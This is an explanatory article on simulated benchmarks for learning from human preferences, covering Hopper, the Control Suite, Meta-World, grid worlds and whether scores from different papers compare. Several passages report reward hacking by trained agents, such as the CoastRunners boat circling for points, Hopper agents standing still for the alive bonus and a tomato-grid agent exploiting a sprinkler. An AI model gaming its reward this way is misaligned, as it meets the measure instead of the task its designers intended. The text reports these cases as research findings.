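# Benchmark environments for learning from human preferences, and whether results from different papers can be compared

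## How learning from preferences is tested in simulation

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead needs a reward function, a formula written in advance that gives the agent a number after every action. Good reward functions are hard to write. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) cite the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where the goal was to finish the race quickly but an agent earned the most reward by spinning in a circle, on fire and hitting other boats. A person who could not write the right reward function can still usually tell which of two clips shows the better driving.

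Researchers mostly test these methods on simulated tasks that already have a reward function. They hide the function from the agent, use it instead of a person to answer the preference comparisons, and use it again to score the trained agent. This is inexpensive and produces a numerical score, but the score also depends on details of the task unrelated to the learning method, such as how long an episode lasts or whether it ends when the agent falls over. Researchers often change these details, and not always in the same way, so results that two papers report under the same task name may come from different tests.

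### Rewards, returns and the ends of episodes

At each step, a simulated agent receives a state (for a robot, typically its joint angles and velocities), picks an action (the torques to apply at the joints) and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each step. An episode is one run from a starting state until the simulator resets. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and the horizon is the maximum number of steps an episode can last.

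Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted version of the return,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.995, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Published scores often use the plain sum. Muslimani and Taylor, for instance, compare final performance by undiscounted return, so the quantity an agent trains on and the quantity in the results table can differ before anyone has modified anything.

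Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, part of the documentation for the widely used environment library Gymnasium, the robot's reward at each step is 1 point for being "healthy" (the alive bonus), plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. By default, the episode ends when the torso drops below a height of 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, or after 1,000 steps. Ignoring the torque penalty, a robot that stands still for all 1,000 steps collects a return of 1,000. This is more than a robot collects if it travels at 2 metres per second and falls after 300 steps, which gives 300 × (1 + 2) = 900. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained an agent without discounting and saw it learn much the same strategy of staying in place and collecting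 the bonus.

Hopper's episodes can end in two ways, and learning code has to treat them differently. Falling over is termination, because the agent's behaviour ends the episode. Reaching step 1,000 is a cut-off, which Gymnasium calls truncation. Most algorithms estimate each state's value, which is the return the agent can expect from there on. Nothing follows a termination, so the value is zero. Pardo and colleagues describe the usual convention as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and where it receives no reward. After a cut-off, the robot may still be upright and able to continue, so the algorithm should add its estimate of the return that would have followed. Older versions of the library merged the two endings into one "done" signal, and a lot of code handled them incorrectly. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post explaining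 why its developers split the signal, reports that of the top four tutorials Google returned for one popular algorithm in July 2022, only one handled the difference correctly.

Treating the time limit as part of the task can also change what the same robot learns. When Pardo and colleagues gave the Hopper agent the remaining time as an input, it learned to jump and fall forward as time ran out to gain some distance, which they call a "photo finish". When they instead treated the limit as an interruption, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

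### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the approach to deep neural networks, and later work has largely kept their loop:

1. The agent acts in the environment under its current policy.
2. The software picks pairs of segments, short stretches of that behaviour, and a teacher says which of each pair is better. The teacher may also call a tie or decline to compare.
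3. A supervised learning step fits a reward model, a neural network that turns a state and action into a number, to all the comparisons collected so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the reward model's output. The new policy behaves differently, its behaviour supplies new segments, and the loop starts again.

The segments in Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks lasted 1.5 seconds, which is 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. The repetition in step 4 matters because when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long volleys.

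Step 3 needs some assumption about how rewards turn into choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model for paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's outputs over segment A, and R(B) for segment B. Then

P(teacher prefers A) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

In an example with two three-step segments, the model assigns A the rewards 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 2, and B the rewards 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which sum to 1. The exponentials of these sums are 7.39 and 2.72, so the probability that the teacher prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where a difference in points predicts how often one player beats another.

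Fitting the model means adjusting the network to make the teacher's choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the teacher's choice. With a probability of 0.73 for A, the penalty is 0.31 if the teacher preferred A and 1.31 if the teacher preferred B, in which case the fitting procedure adjusts the two sums in B's favour. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 0.73 to about 0.71 and keeps any predicted probability from reaching 0 or 1.

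Only the difference between the two sums enters the formula. Adding 5 to the reward at every step of both segments changes the sums to 17 and 16 but leaves the probability at 0.73. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward. Christiano and colleagues noted this and rescaled the model's outputs to have a mean of zero. When every episode lasts the same number of steps, the zero point doesn't matter, because adding a constant shifts every policy's return by the same amount. When the agent can end an episode early, the constant matters a great deal. The same comparisons can fit a reward model whose outputs are all positive, which encourages long episodes, or one whose outputs are all negative, which encourages the agent to end the episode at once by falling over.

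### Why researchers use tasks with a known reward

The first reason to use computer-generated labels is speed. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average, and the experiments needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. On the robot tasks, the researchers averaged five runs for each setting with computer-generated labels but managed only one run with human labels. Muslimani and Taylor chose tasks because they need few comparisons and asked participants for just 40 or 48 per method, but each trial still took 1 to 1.5 hours. Answering alone should take minutes, so most of that time presumably went on instructions and waiting for the agent to train.

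The second reason is that researchers can't score what an agent has learned without a known reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, that nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head. When Christiano and colleagues taught the Hopper to do backflips, they had no reward function to check the behaviour against and little evidence to offer besides videos.

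A simulated teacher solves both problems. The simplest is a program that adds up the hidden reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the larger sum. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) defines its "scripted teacher" this way. Lee and colleagues added variants that make mistakes or imitate other human failings. Researchers still simulate mistakes. For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses a scripted labeller and corrupts 16% or 28% of its labels.

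It is less clear how well such a program stands in for a person. On the robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on one task, where they were better. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the same method with both kinds of label on seven datasets. The average scores were 78.6 with the scripted teacher and 75.5 with people, but on one of the walking datasets the score fell from 108.1 with the scripted teacher to 90.8 with people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also found only a small gap for its own method, which learns from ratings.

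Other evidence suggests that scripted labels can differ from human ones in ways that matter. One of the rival methods in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, so the choice of labels can change how methods rank. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a study with five volunteers in which, for some comparisons, most labellers preferred the segment with the lower return, even though the interface displayed the returns, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) rejects summed segment reward as a model of human judgement and argues that labels should follow regret, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best available. Because regret takes so much computation, the paper compares whole episodes instead.

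Still, most of the evidence for many methods comes from simulated teachers. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024, and fewer than half had tested their algorithm with human participants other than their own authors. This limits what can be concluded from benchmark scores about learning from people. Results from two papers may still be comparable if both used the same teacher on the same task.

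### The lesson, the exam and the rules

The hidden reward both generates the preference labels and scores the finished agent, so an agent with a simulated teacher is normally trained and tested on the same objective. Human labellers taught a slightly different objective in Christiano and colleagues' experiments on Ant, a four-legged robot. They had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and the resulting agent scored higher on the task's true reward than the agents trained on synthetic labels.

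The environment's own rules are a third source of information, one that doesn't come from the teacher. If falling ends the episode and the reward model happens to output positive numbers, the agent can collect more reward by staying upright, even before anyone has compared a fall with anything else. The documentation of imitation, a code library for imitation and reward learning, gives an extreme case. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and the episode ends when the pole drops, and in MountainCar, where the episode ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, a method can solve the task by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. Information can also leak through what the reward model sees. Atari games display the score on the screen, so Christiano and colleagues covered it with a black patch to keep the reward model from reading it.

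A change to a task can therefore affect training, evaluation, or both. Removing the torque cost from Hopper's reward changes both if the new reward is used to label preferences and to score the trained policy, but it changes only training if the original reward is still used for scoring. Cutting the evaluation episodes from 1,000 steps to 500 changes only evaluation, and it roughly halves the return of a robot that hops steadily, even though the robot behaves the same way. Switching off termination, which takes one argument in Gymnasium, is harder to classify. It removes the information about the task that the agent gets when an episode ends early, lets the teacher see clips of a robot lying on the ground, and requires the researcher to decide what reward a fallen robot earns for the rest of the episode.

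Researchers disagree about whether to make such changes. The imitation documentation recommends testing reward-learning methods only in fixed-horizon environments, where every episode lasts the same number of steps, and by default the library blocks training of several algorithms in other environments. On this view, a benchmark for preference learning should contain no hints except the preferences. The case for leaving the tasks unchanged rests on a concern Lee and colleagues raised when they proposed B-Pref, that algorithms and design decisions are hard to compare across papers without consistent evaluation. Removing termination from Hopper gives a cleaner test of preference learning, but the resulting scores are no longer directly comparable with those published for the standard task.

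## The continuous-control tasks in common use

In a continuous-control task, an action is a list of real numbers, such as the torque at each joint of a robot. Hardly any of the tasks that preference researchers use were designed to test preference learning. When Lee and colleagues reviewed existing benchmarks in 2021, they found some for learning from fixed datasets, generalisation, adapting to new tasks and safety, but none for learning from preferences. Their own benchmark, B-Pref, uses two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks from suites that other researchers had built for ordinary reinforcement learning. Each task came with a horizon, a termination rule and a reward, chosen by people who expected the agent to see the reward.

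Lee and colleagues limited B-Pref to tasks where the agent receives joint positions and velocities instead of camera images, and where the reward is dense, meaning that it reflects partial progress at nearly every step. Using images would also have tested how well a network learns to interpret them. If the reward were sparse, given only on success, the benchmark would have tested whether the agent can find the goal by exploring. Most of the tasks below share both features.

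### What the agent controls

The oldest tasks in common use are the locomotion tasks that OpenAI released with its Gym library in 2016 and that the Farama Foundation now maintains in Gymnasium. They run on MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg and three powered joints. HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner with six powered joints, and Walker2d is an upright, two-legged walker, also with six. Ant has four legs and eight powered joints, and Swimmer is a chain of three links with two powered joints that moves through a fluid. In all five, the agent sets the torques and is rewarded for moving forward. Christiano and colleagues tested their method on tasks from this family, which gave later researchers results to compare with their own. The tasks are also convenient because standard reinforcement learning code already runs on them, and a researcher can swap in a learned reward without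 changing the rest.

The DeepMind Control Suite, which Yuval Tassa and colleagues released in 2018, uses the same simulator but has its own robots and rewards. Its tasks often share a robot. Walker-walk and Walker-run, for example, differ only in the target speed in the hidden reward, so an agent learning from preferences has to infer that speed from the teacher's choices. B-Pref uses Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk. Quadruped, a four-legged robot, is harder to control than Walker. Its state has 78 numbers, compared with 17 for the suite's Cheetah (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025, *PB²*).

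Meta-World is a collection of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm at a table. Each action consists of four numbers, three for moving the hand and one for opening or closing the gripper. B-Pref includes Button Press and Sweep Into, in which the arm sweeps a puck into a hole. These tasks let researchers test preference learning on handling objects as well as on walking. Driss and colleagues left Meta-World out because its tasks often need 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons, which they consider unrealistic for a human teacher.

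In Lunar Lander, a Gymnasium task outside the MuJoCo family, the agent fires a small spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. By default the agent picks one of four engine commands, so the task counts as continuous control only with an optional setting that gives the agent a throttle. The task suits preference research because people can prefer different ways of landing safely. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave their simulated users preferences about whether the craft should approach from the left or the right and how fast it should descend.

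Robotics researchers often build their own tasks. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used a simulated car in traffic for an influential 2017 paper on choosing which comparisons to ask for. Tung and colleagues have a robot arm carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, where the user may not want it to pass over a laptop. In another of their tasks, a delivery robot picks a route through a street network, and the user cares which surfaces it crosses. Tasks like these usually describe each piece of behaviour with a few features, such as path length or the distance covered on grass. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the method has to learn the weights.

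### The default settings

The table gives the default settings for the tasks that have a standard specification. The entries follow the Farama Foundation's documentation for the MuJoCo tasks (version 5) and Lunar Lander, and the published code for the other two suites. Some of these settings differ in older versions. "Effort" is the sum of the squared actions, where each action lies between −1 and 1.

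| Task | Horizon (steps) | What ends an episode early | Reward per step | Usual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | Nothing | Forward speed − 0.1 × effort | Return |
| Swimmer | 1,000 | Nothing | Forward speed − 0.0001 × effort | Return |
| Hopper | 1,000 | Torso below 0.7 m, tilt beyond 0.2 radians, or an extreme state value | 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × effort | Return |
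| Walker2d | 1,000 | Torso outside 0.8–2 m, or tilt beyond 1 radian | 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × effort | Return |
| Ant | 1,000 | Torso outside 0.2–1 m | 1 + forward speed − 0.5 × effort − a penalty for contact forces | Return |
| Walker-walk (Control Suite) | 1,000 | Nothing | 0 to 1, for posture and for speed up to 1 m/s | Return, at most 1,000 |
| Quadruped-walk (Control Suite) | 1,000 | Nothing | 0 to 1, for posture and for speed up to 0.5 m/s | Return, at most 1,000 |
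| Cheetah-run (Control Suite) | 1,000 | Nothing | 0 to 1, for speed up to 10 m/s | Return, at most 1,000 |
| Button Press, Sweep Into (Meta-World) | 500 | Nothing | 0 to 10, for reaching and moving the object | Success rate |
| Lunar Lander | 1,000 | Crashing, drifting off the side, or coming to rest | Progress towards a slow, level landing on the pad − fuel; ±100 at the end | Return; 200 counts as solved |

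Five of these tasks reward speed and penalize effort, but the size of the effort penalty varies widely. With every joint at full torque, the penalty per step is 0.0002 in Swimmer, 0.003 in Hopper, 0.006 in Walker2d, 0.6 in HalfCheetah and 4 in Ant. An Ant that uses full torque without moving forward loses at least 3 points per step, even after its alive bonus. Removing the effort term therefore barely changes Hopper but makes Ant a different task.

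Tasks with similar names can also have different rewards. HalfCheetah and the Control Suite's Cheetah-run have similar bodies, but a robot running at a steady 5 metres per second earns about 5,000 in HalfCheetah, before the effort penalty, and about 500 in Cheetah-run.

In Meta-World, the teacher's preferences and the final score are based on different measures. Lee and colleagues and Muslimani and Taylor both label comparisons with the dense reward but report the share of episodes in which the arm completes the task. An arm that waits beside a button for a whole episode without pressing it collects some reward at every step but scores zero, so a method could fit the teacher's preferences fairly well and still appear to fail.

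### Hopper, term by term

Hopper's reward at each step is

1 + v − 0.001 × (a₁² + a₂² + a₃²),

where v is the forward speed in metres per second and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the actions at the three joints. The 1 is the alive bonus. Each step covers 0.008 seconds of simulated time, so a full episode of 1,000 steps lasts 8 seconds. Suppose the torso moves forward by 0.016 metres in one step and the three actions are 0.5, −0.5 and 1. The speed is 0.016 / 0.008 = 2 metres per second and the effort is 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5, which costs 0.0015. The reward is 1 + 2 − 0.0015 = 2.9985.

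The speed at each step is the distance covered divided by 0.008, so adding up the speeds over an episode gives the total distance multiplied by 125. This makes the return easy to read:

return = healthy steps + 125 × metres travelled − 0.001 × total effort.

The last term cannot exceed 3 points in an episode. There are 125 steps in a second, so staying upright for a second earns the same reward as moving forward one metre.

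For a step to count as healthy, height and tilt must stay within their limits, and the remaining positions and velocities must stay between −100 and 100. The second requirement mostly catches numerical failures in the simulation.

Hopper's tilt limit of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) is much stricter than Walker2d's limit of 1 radian (about 57 degrees). A Hopper leaning forward by 15 degrees might look good to a person watching a clip, but by default the lean ends the episode. The backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught their Hopper is impossible under this rule, because the torso has to turn through a full circle. The health condition therefore restricts how the robot can move, whatever the teacher prefers.

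The agent can't learn about the alive bonus from labels that compare short segments of equal length. An unhealthy step ends the episode, so practically every step the teacher can see carries the same bonus, and the bonuses cancel out. The alive bonus still counts in the final score, because episodes differ in length.

The bonus doesn't cancel when the teacher compares whole episodes. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, do this with Hopper to test a method that avoids assuming an exact formula for how rewards turn into choices. In one of their set-ups, each of 101 simulated judges prefers the first of two episodes with probability

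1 / (1 + exp(−0.001 × difference in return)).

In the earlier example, a robot that stands still gets a return of 1,000, and one that hops and falls after 300 steps gets 900. Leaving out effort, each judge prefers the robot that stands still with a probability of about 0.52. Without the alive bonus, the returns would be 0 and 600, and that probability would drop to about 0.35. The bonus therefore determines which robot most of the judges prefer.

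The formula for the return also implies that very different behaviours can earn the same Hopper score. Zhang and Ying report an average of 3,055 for their method with these judges. If the robot stayed up for the full 8 seconds, it travelled about 16 metres and earned a third of its score from the alive bonus. A rival method, Online DPO, averaged 1,250. A robot could reach that score by hopping at 2 metres per second and falling after about 417 steps, or by staying upright for the whole episode and moving forward only 2 metres. A person would judge these two behaviours very differently. The lowest score, 195, came from the standard approach of fitting a reward model and then training on it. This score is less ambiguous because, unless the robot moved backwards, it can't have stayed up for much more than 195 steps, or 1.6 seconds.

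HalfCheetah has no alive bonus, so a robot that does nothing earns no reward. With the same judges, the reward-model approach averaged 9 on this task, so the robot earned almost nothing for forward progress once the effort penalty was subtracted. It scored low because it went nowhere, whereas the low score in the other task came from falling.

### The Control Suite's bounded reward

Each step of the Control Suite tasks above pays between 0 and 1, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps, so every return lies between 0 and 1,000. The suite gets there by scoring each part of the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1 and combining the scores. In Walker-walk, the reward is

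posture × (1 + 5 × speed score) / 6.

The posture score is 1 when the torso is high enough and fully upright. The speed score rises linearly from 0 at a standstill to 1 at 1 metre per second, and stays at 1 above that speed. An upright walker that doesn't move earns 1/6 per step, or about 167 over the episode. It earns about 583 at half a metre per second and the full 1,000 at 1 metre per second or more. A Hopper that stays up for a whole episode earns 1,000 standing still, 2,000 at 1 metre per second and 3,000 at 2 metres per second, and its reward is limited only by what its body can physically do.

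Equal scores on different tasks can reflect different levels of performance, even on a bounded scale. In Quadruped-walk, a robot that stands upright without moving receives half the maximum return, because the speed score is 0.5 at zero speed. A return of 500 can therefore come from a robot that has never taken a step, whereas in Walker-walk it requires real forward movement.

The tasks also differ in what happens after a fall. When a Control Suite walker falls, its posture score drops, but the episode continues and the robot can try to get up. The fall appears in the segments that the teacher compares, and an agent trained on preferences has to learn from those comparisons that lying down is bad. In Hopper, a fall ends the episode by default, so neither the agent nor the teacher sees what comes after it.

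Knowing the limits of the reward is useful to researchers. Muslimani and Taylor start training by collecting 50,000 steps of random behaviour and labelling every step with the lowest reward the environment can give, before asking the teacher anything. If the reward can't go below 0, that label is 0. In HalfCheetah, the lowest possible reward depends on how fast the robot can run backwards, and it would be a poor label for random behaviour, which earns close to 0.

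The upper limit gives readers a rough sense of scale. Driss and colleagues tested their method on Walker-walk with a teacher that answers at random when two segments have returns within 10% of each other. It reached about 750, against roughly 400 and 350 for two earlier methods, QPA and PEBBLE, so it collected three quarters of the available reward. (Driss and colleagues also describe these rewards as including control penalties, but the suite's code for the tasks they used contains none.) B-Pref uses a different yardstick for its walking tasks. Lee and colleagues divide the agent's average return by that of an agent trained on the true reward:

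normalised return = return from preferences / return from the true reward.

If the first agent averages 700 and the second 900, the normalised return is 700/900, or about 0.78. This ratio depends on how well the second agent learned as well as on the method under test.

### What recent papers use

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 give a sense of current practice, though they are too few to be a survey of the field. No continuous-control task appears in more than two of them. Muslimani and Taylor (ICLR 2025) and Driss and colleagues both use three Control Suite tasks: Walker-walk, Cheetah-run and Quadruped-walk. HalfCheetah appears in Zhang and Ying's paper and in *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026). Every other continuous-control task appears in only one paper.

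Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk are the strongest candidates for shared tasks, because they were also the two walking tasks in B-Pref. Code reuse partly explains why these tasks are shared. Driss and colleagues built their code on QPA's, which was built on B-Pref's. Anyone who starts from this code gets the tasks and the simulated teachers with it, and can run the older methods for comparison with little extra work.

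The amount of feedback varies with the task. Driss and colleagues allowed 100 comparisons for Cheetah-run and Walker-walk, 250 for Walker-run and 1,000 for Quadruped-walk, all with 500,000 steps of training. Muslimani and Taylor also set the budget according to each task's difficulty, and gave every method the same budget within a task. They added Cartpole-swingup, in which a cart swings a hanging pole upright, and five Meta-World tasks that are not in B-Pref: Hammer, Door-unlock, Door-lock, Drawer-open and Window-open. Adding their pre-training step to four existing methods on nine tasks significantly improved the final score or the speed of learning in 23 of 36 cases, and never significantly hurt performance.

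HalfCheetah's appearance in both papers is weaker evidence of a shared standard, since Zhang and Ying are authors of both. The later paper drops Hopper. Assmus and colleagues tested how their method, which learns from segments without a reward model, performs as episodes get longer. They excluded MuJoCo tasks where episodes very often end before the horizon and used Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. Ant's episodes can also end early by default, so the criterion was how often this happens. Because returns grow with the horizon, they reported the average reward per step instead. Zhang and Ying kept the default horizon of 1,000 and reported the return, so the HalfCheetah scores in the two papers are on different scales.

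None of the five uses Walker2d, although researchers still use fixed datasets recorded in it and in Hopper. Button Press and Sweep Into are also missing, so half of B-Pref's original task list is unused in this small sample.

Only Driss and colleagues use PointMaze, in which the agent pushes a small ball through a maze to a goal, and they replace its reward. The original reward depends on the straight-line distance to the goal, so it can favour pressing against a wall when the goal is on the other side. The new reward is higher along the correct route through the corridors, which they say is closer to what a person would prefer. With 20 comparisons, their method had an average return of 146 and QPA had 111. Both were measured under the new reward, so they can't be compared with returns under the original.

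Tung and colleagues depart furthest from the standard set-up by deliberately varying the environment, because a pair of clips can reveal more about a person's preferences in one setting than in another. Their method sets the wind strength in Lunar Lander, the positions of the objects on the table and the surfaces of the streets to produce the comparison that should be most informative. Each of ten simulated users has a different set of true weights. The score is the correlation between the learned reward and the true one over a range of feature values, so it measures the reward model itself, not the performance of an agent that uses it. The final correlations were 0.998 for Lunar Lander, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for the streets.

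The same paper also tested 25 people, who each answered six comparisons per task with each method. They were told to keep the coffee away from electronics in one task and the delivery robot off asphalt in the other. The participants supplied the labels, but the researchers still wrote the reward used for scoring, by turning these instructions into weights such as −2 for passing over electronics and −0.1 for passing over fruit. On the table task, the median correlation with this reward was 0.97 for the paper's method and 0.75 and 0.51 for two alternatives. On the street task, it was 0.78, compared with 0.57 and 0.38.

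## Grid worlds and other small test environments

The robots in the last section can be in infinitely many states. A grid world has a few dozen or a few hundred, because the agent occupies one cell of a board and usually moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. With so few states, a researcher can calculate the best possible policy exactly. The usual method, value iteration, gives every state s a value V(s) and keeps applying

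V(s) = the largest, over all actions, of r + γV(s′)

until the values stop changing. Here r is the reward for the action and s′ is the state it leads to. (If an action can have several outcomes, the formula averages over them.) In each state, the best policy takes the action that gives the largest total.

Researchers can use grid worlds to separate two causes of failure that look the same in a robot task. When a Hopper trained from preferences scores badly, the reward model may be wrong, or the reinforcement learning algorithm may have failed to maximise a good reward model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, rule out the second cause. They fit a reward function to comparisons, find the best policy for it by value iteration, and score that policy under the true reward, so any shortfall comes from the learned reward.

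Small tasks also make a learned reward easy to inspect, since a researcher can print it cell by cell, and they take little compute. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) averages 100 runs of each algorithm, while Christiano and colleagues averaged five per setting on their robot tasks.

No grid world is standard in the way that HalfCheetah or Walker-walk is. The papers discussed below date from 2019 to 2025, and most build their own grids or alter borrowed ones. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020), for example, compares its algorithm with the one from the 2019 paper. It uses that paper's method of generating random test problems but doubles the number of states from 10 to 20, and it adds a 4 × 4 grid. Even papers that share an author can use different grids. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell co-wrote both the delivery-grid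 paper and the tomato-grid paper described below.

### Cliff Walking

Cliff Walking is the strongest candidate for a shared task because it comes with Gymnasium. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts at S, the goal is G, and the ten cells marked C are the cliff.

```
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .
S C C C C C C C C C C G
```

Each ordinary move gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start, but the episode continues until the agent reaches the goal. The shortest safe path goes up one cell, right along the cliff edge for 11 cells and down one, for a total of 13 moves and a return of −13. Without discounting, value iteration gives −1 for the cell above the goal, −2 for the cell to its left, and so on back to −13 at the start. The agent can move from 37 cells in 4 directions, so a complete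 table of learned rewards has 148 entries.

Cliff Walking's original rewards are awkward for preference learning because every move that avoids both the cliff and the goal earns the same reward. A simulated teacher that adds up rewards over segments of equal length therefore can't distinguish an agent walking towards the goal from one walking in circles. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) uses Cliff Walking with fixed-length episodes and different rewards.

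### The delivery grid

Knox and colleagues doubt that people compare behaviour by adding up rewards, and they built a grid world to test this. The agent is a delivery van on a 10 × 10 board. The episode ends when the van reaches the destination, for a reward of 50, or hits a sheep, for a reward of −50. Every other move has a reward of −1 on white road and −2 on brick. A coin in the cell adds 1 to that reward, and a roadblock subtracts 1. Coins don't disappear, but the van can't gain reward by driving over the same one repeatedly, because a coin at best cancels the penalty for the road. If the van tries to drive into a house or off the board, it stays where it is and still gets the surface penalty. Each episode starts on a random cell.

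The researchers wanted a task in which people could easily recognise bad driving but would struggle to find the best route, as in many real tasks. They recruited people online, explained the rewards as dollar amounts, let them drive the van, then asked each for 40 to 50 comparisons. After removing participants who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

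They then tested two accounts of these choices. Under the usual account, people prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. Under the alternative, they prefer the one with less regret, its shortfall from the best behaviour. When every move has a certain outcome,

regret = V(first state) − (sum of rewards + V(last state)),

where V is the value under the best policy. Take an agent in Cliff Walking that is 5 moves from the goal, so that V = −5. Two moves towards the goal cost 2 points and leave it at V = −3, for a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two moves away also cost 2 points but leave it at V = −7, for a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The sums of rewards are equal, so the usual account predicts a coin toss. The regret account predicts that a person picks the first segment with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4)), or about 0.98.

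Regret predicted the human choices somewhat better. The average loss per comparison, the negative log-likelihood also used to fit reward models, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The two accounts also led to different learned rewards. With about 180 comparisons or more, both always produced near-optimal policies, but with about 18 to 90, regret did so more often. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward account. Without those pairs, its policies did worse than a van driving at random. All the participants had learned the reward function beforehand, so the experiment is weaker evidence about people who judge by their own goals.

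*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) appears to reuse this domain, but with randomly generated maps of 5 to 10 rows and 3 to 15 columns, and without brick or houses.

### The tomato grid

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* takes one of its four test environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small problems that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017. The agent has 100 steps to water all the tomatoes on a board. The true reward function rewards the first visit to each tomato. A flawed one also rewards standing at a sprinkler, which makes the tomatoes look watered when they are not. The paper rearranges the tomatoes to make the task harder, so its scores aren't comparable with scores from the original layout.

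One of the methods they tested was a preference learner modelled on that of Christiano and colleagues. Its score went up and down as it received more comparisons, and the board made it possible to see why. After 1,800 comparisons, the learner had received many pairs in which the episode with more tomato visits was preferred, and its reward model gave the agent a reward every time it entered a tomato cell, so the agent went to one tomato and stayed there.

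Another method, from *Residual Reward Models*, starts from the flawed reward and learns a correction to it. Its agent headed straight for the sprinkler, so the comparisons covered only the tomatoes along that route. The corrected reward then favoured those tomatoes, and the agent never explored the rest of the board.

### Small problems in theory papers

Papers that prove guarantees about preference learning often test their algorithms on even smaller problems. One example is RiverSwim, a row of six states with two actions, swimming upstream and swimming downstream. A small reward is easy to find downstream. The large reward is at the upstream end, and the agent must keep swimming upstream to reach it, against a current that often holds the agent back. RiverSwim therefore tests whether an algorithm keeps exploring after it has found the small reward.

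*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses RiverSwim, random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, and a version of Mountain Car that rounds the car's position and velocity to give 100 states. In most of the tests, the simulated teacher prefers the first of two episodes with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−difference in return / c)),

where a larger c makes the teacher less reliable. In RiverSwim, c ranges from 0.001 to 10. If one episode's return is higher by 1 point, the teacher picks it practically every time at c = 0.001, 73% of the time at c = 1 and 52% of the time at c = 10. The noise level matters a great deal to the results. On the 4 × 4 grid in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, the paper's algorithm almost always found the exact best policy when c was 0.001. At c = 1, the results of all three methods under comparison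 varied widely from run to run.

Some of these problems are small enough to solve by hand. Knox and colleagues describe one with a single decision. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one earns either w or −10 with equal probability, so the risk is worth taking only if w is more than 10. A teacher who compares summed rewards and never makes a mistake will rank w above 0 and 0 above −10 whether w is 9 or 11, so no number of comparisons can show which action is better. A teacher who makes more mistakes when two rewards are close would be more helpful, because the error rate shows how far apart the rewards are.

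### DERAIL

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, designed a whole suite of small tasks for methods that learn from human preferences or demonstrations. They compare the tasks to unit tests in software, which each check one small part of a program. They followed three design rules:

- **Isolation:** each task tests one ability or one common fault, so that a failure points to its cause.
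- **Parsimony:** each task is as simple as possible, so that it runs quickly and works with many algorithms.
- **Coverage:** the suite as a whole tests a wide range of abilities.

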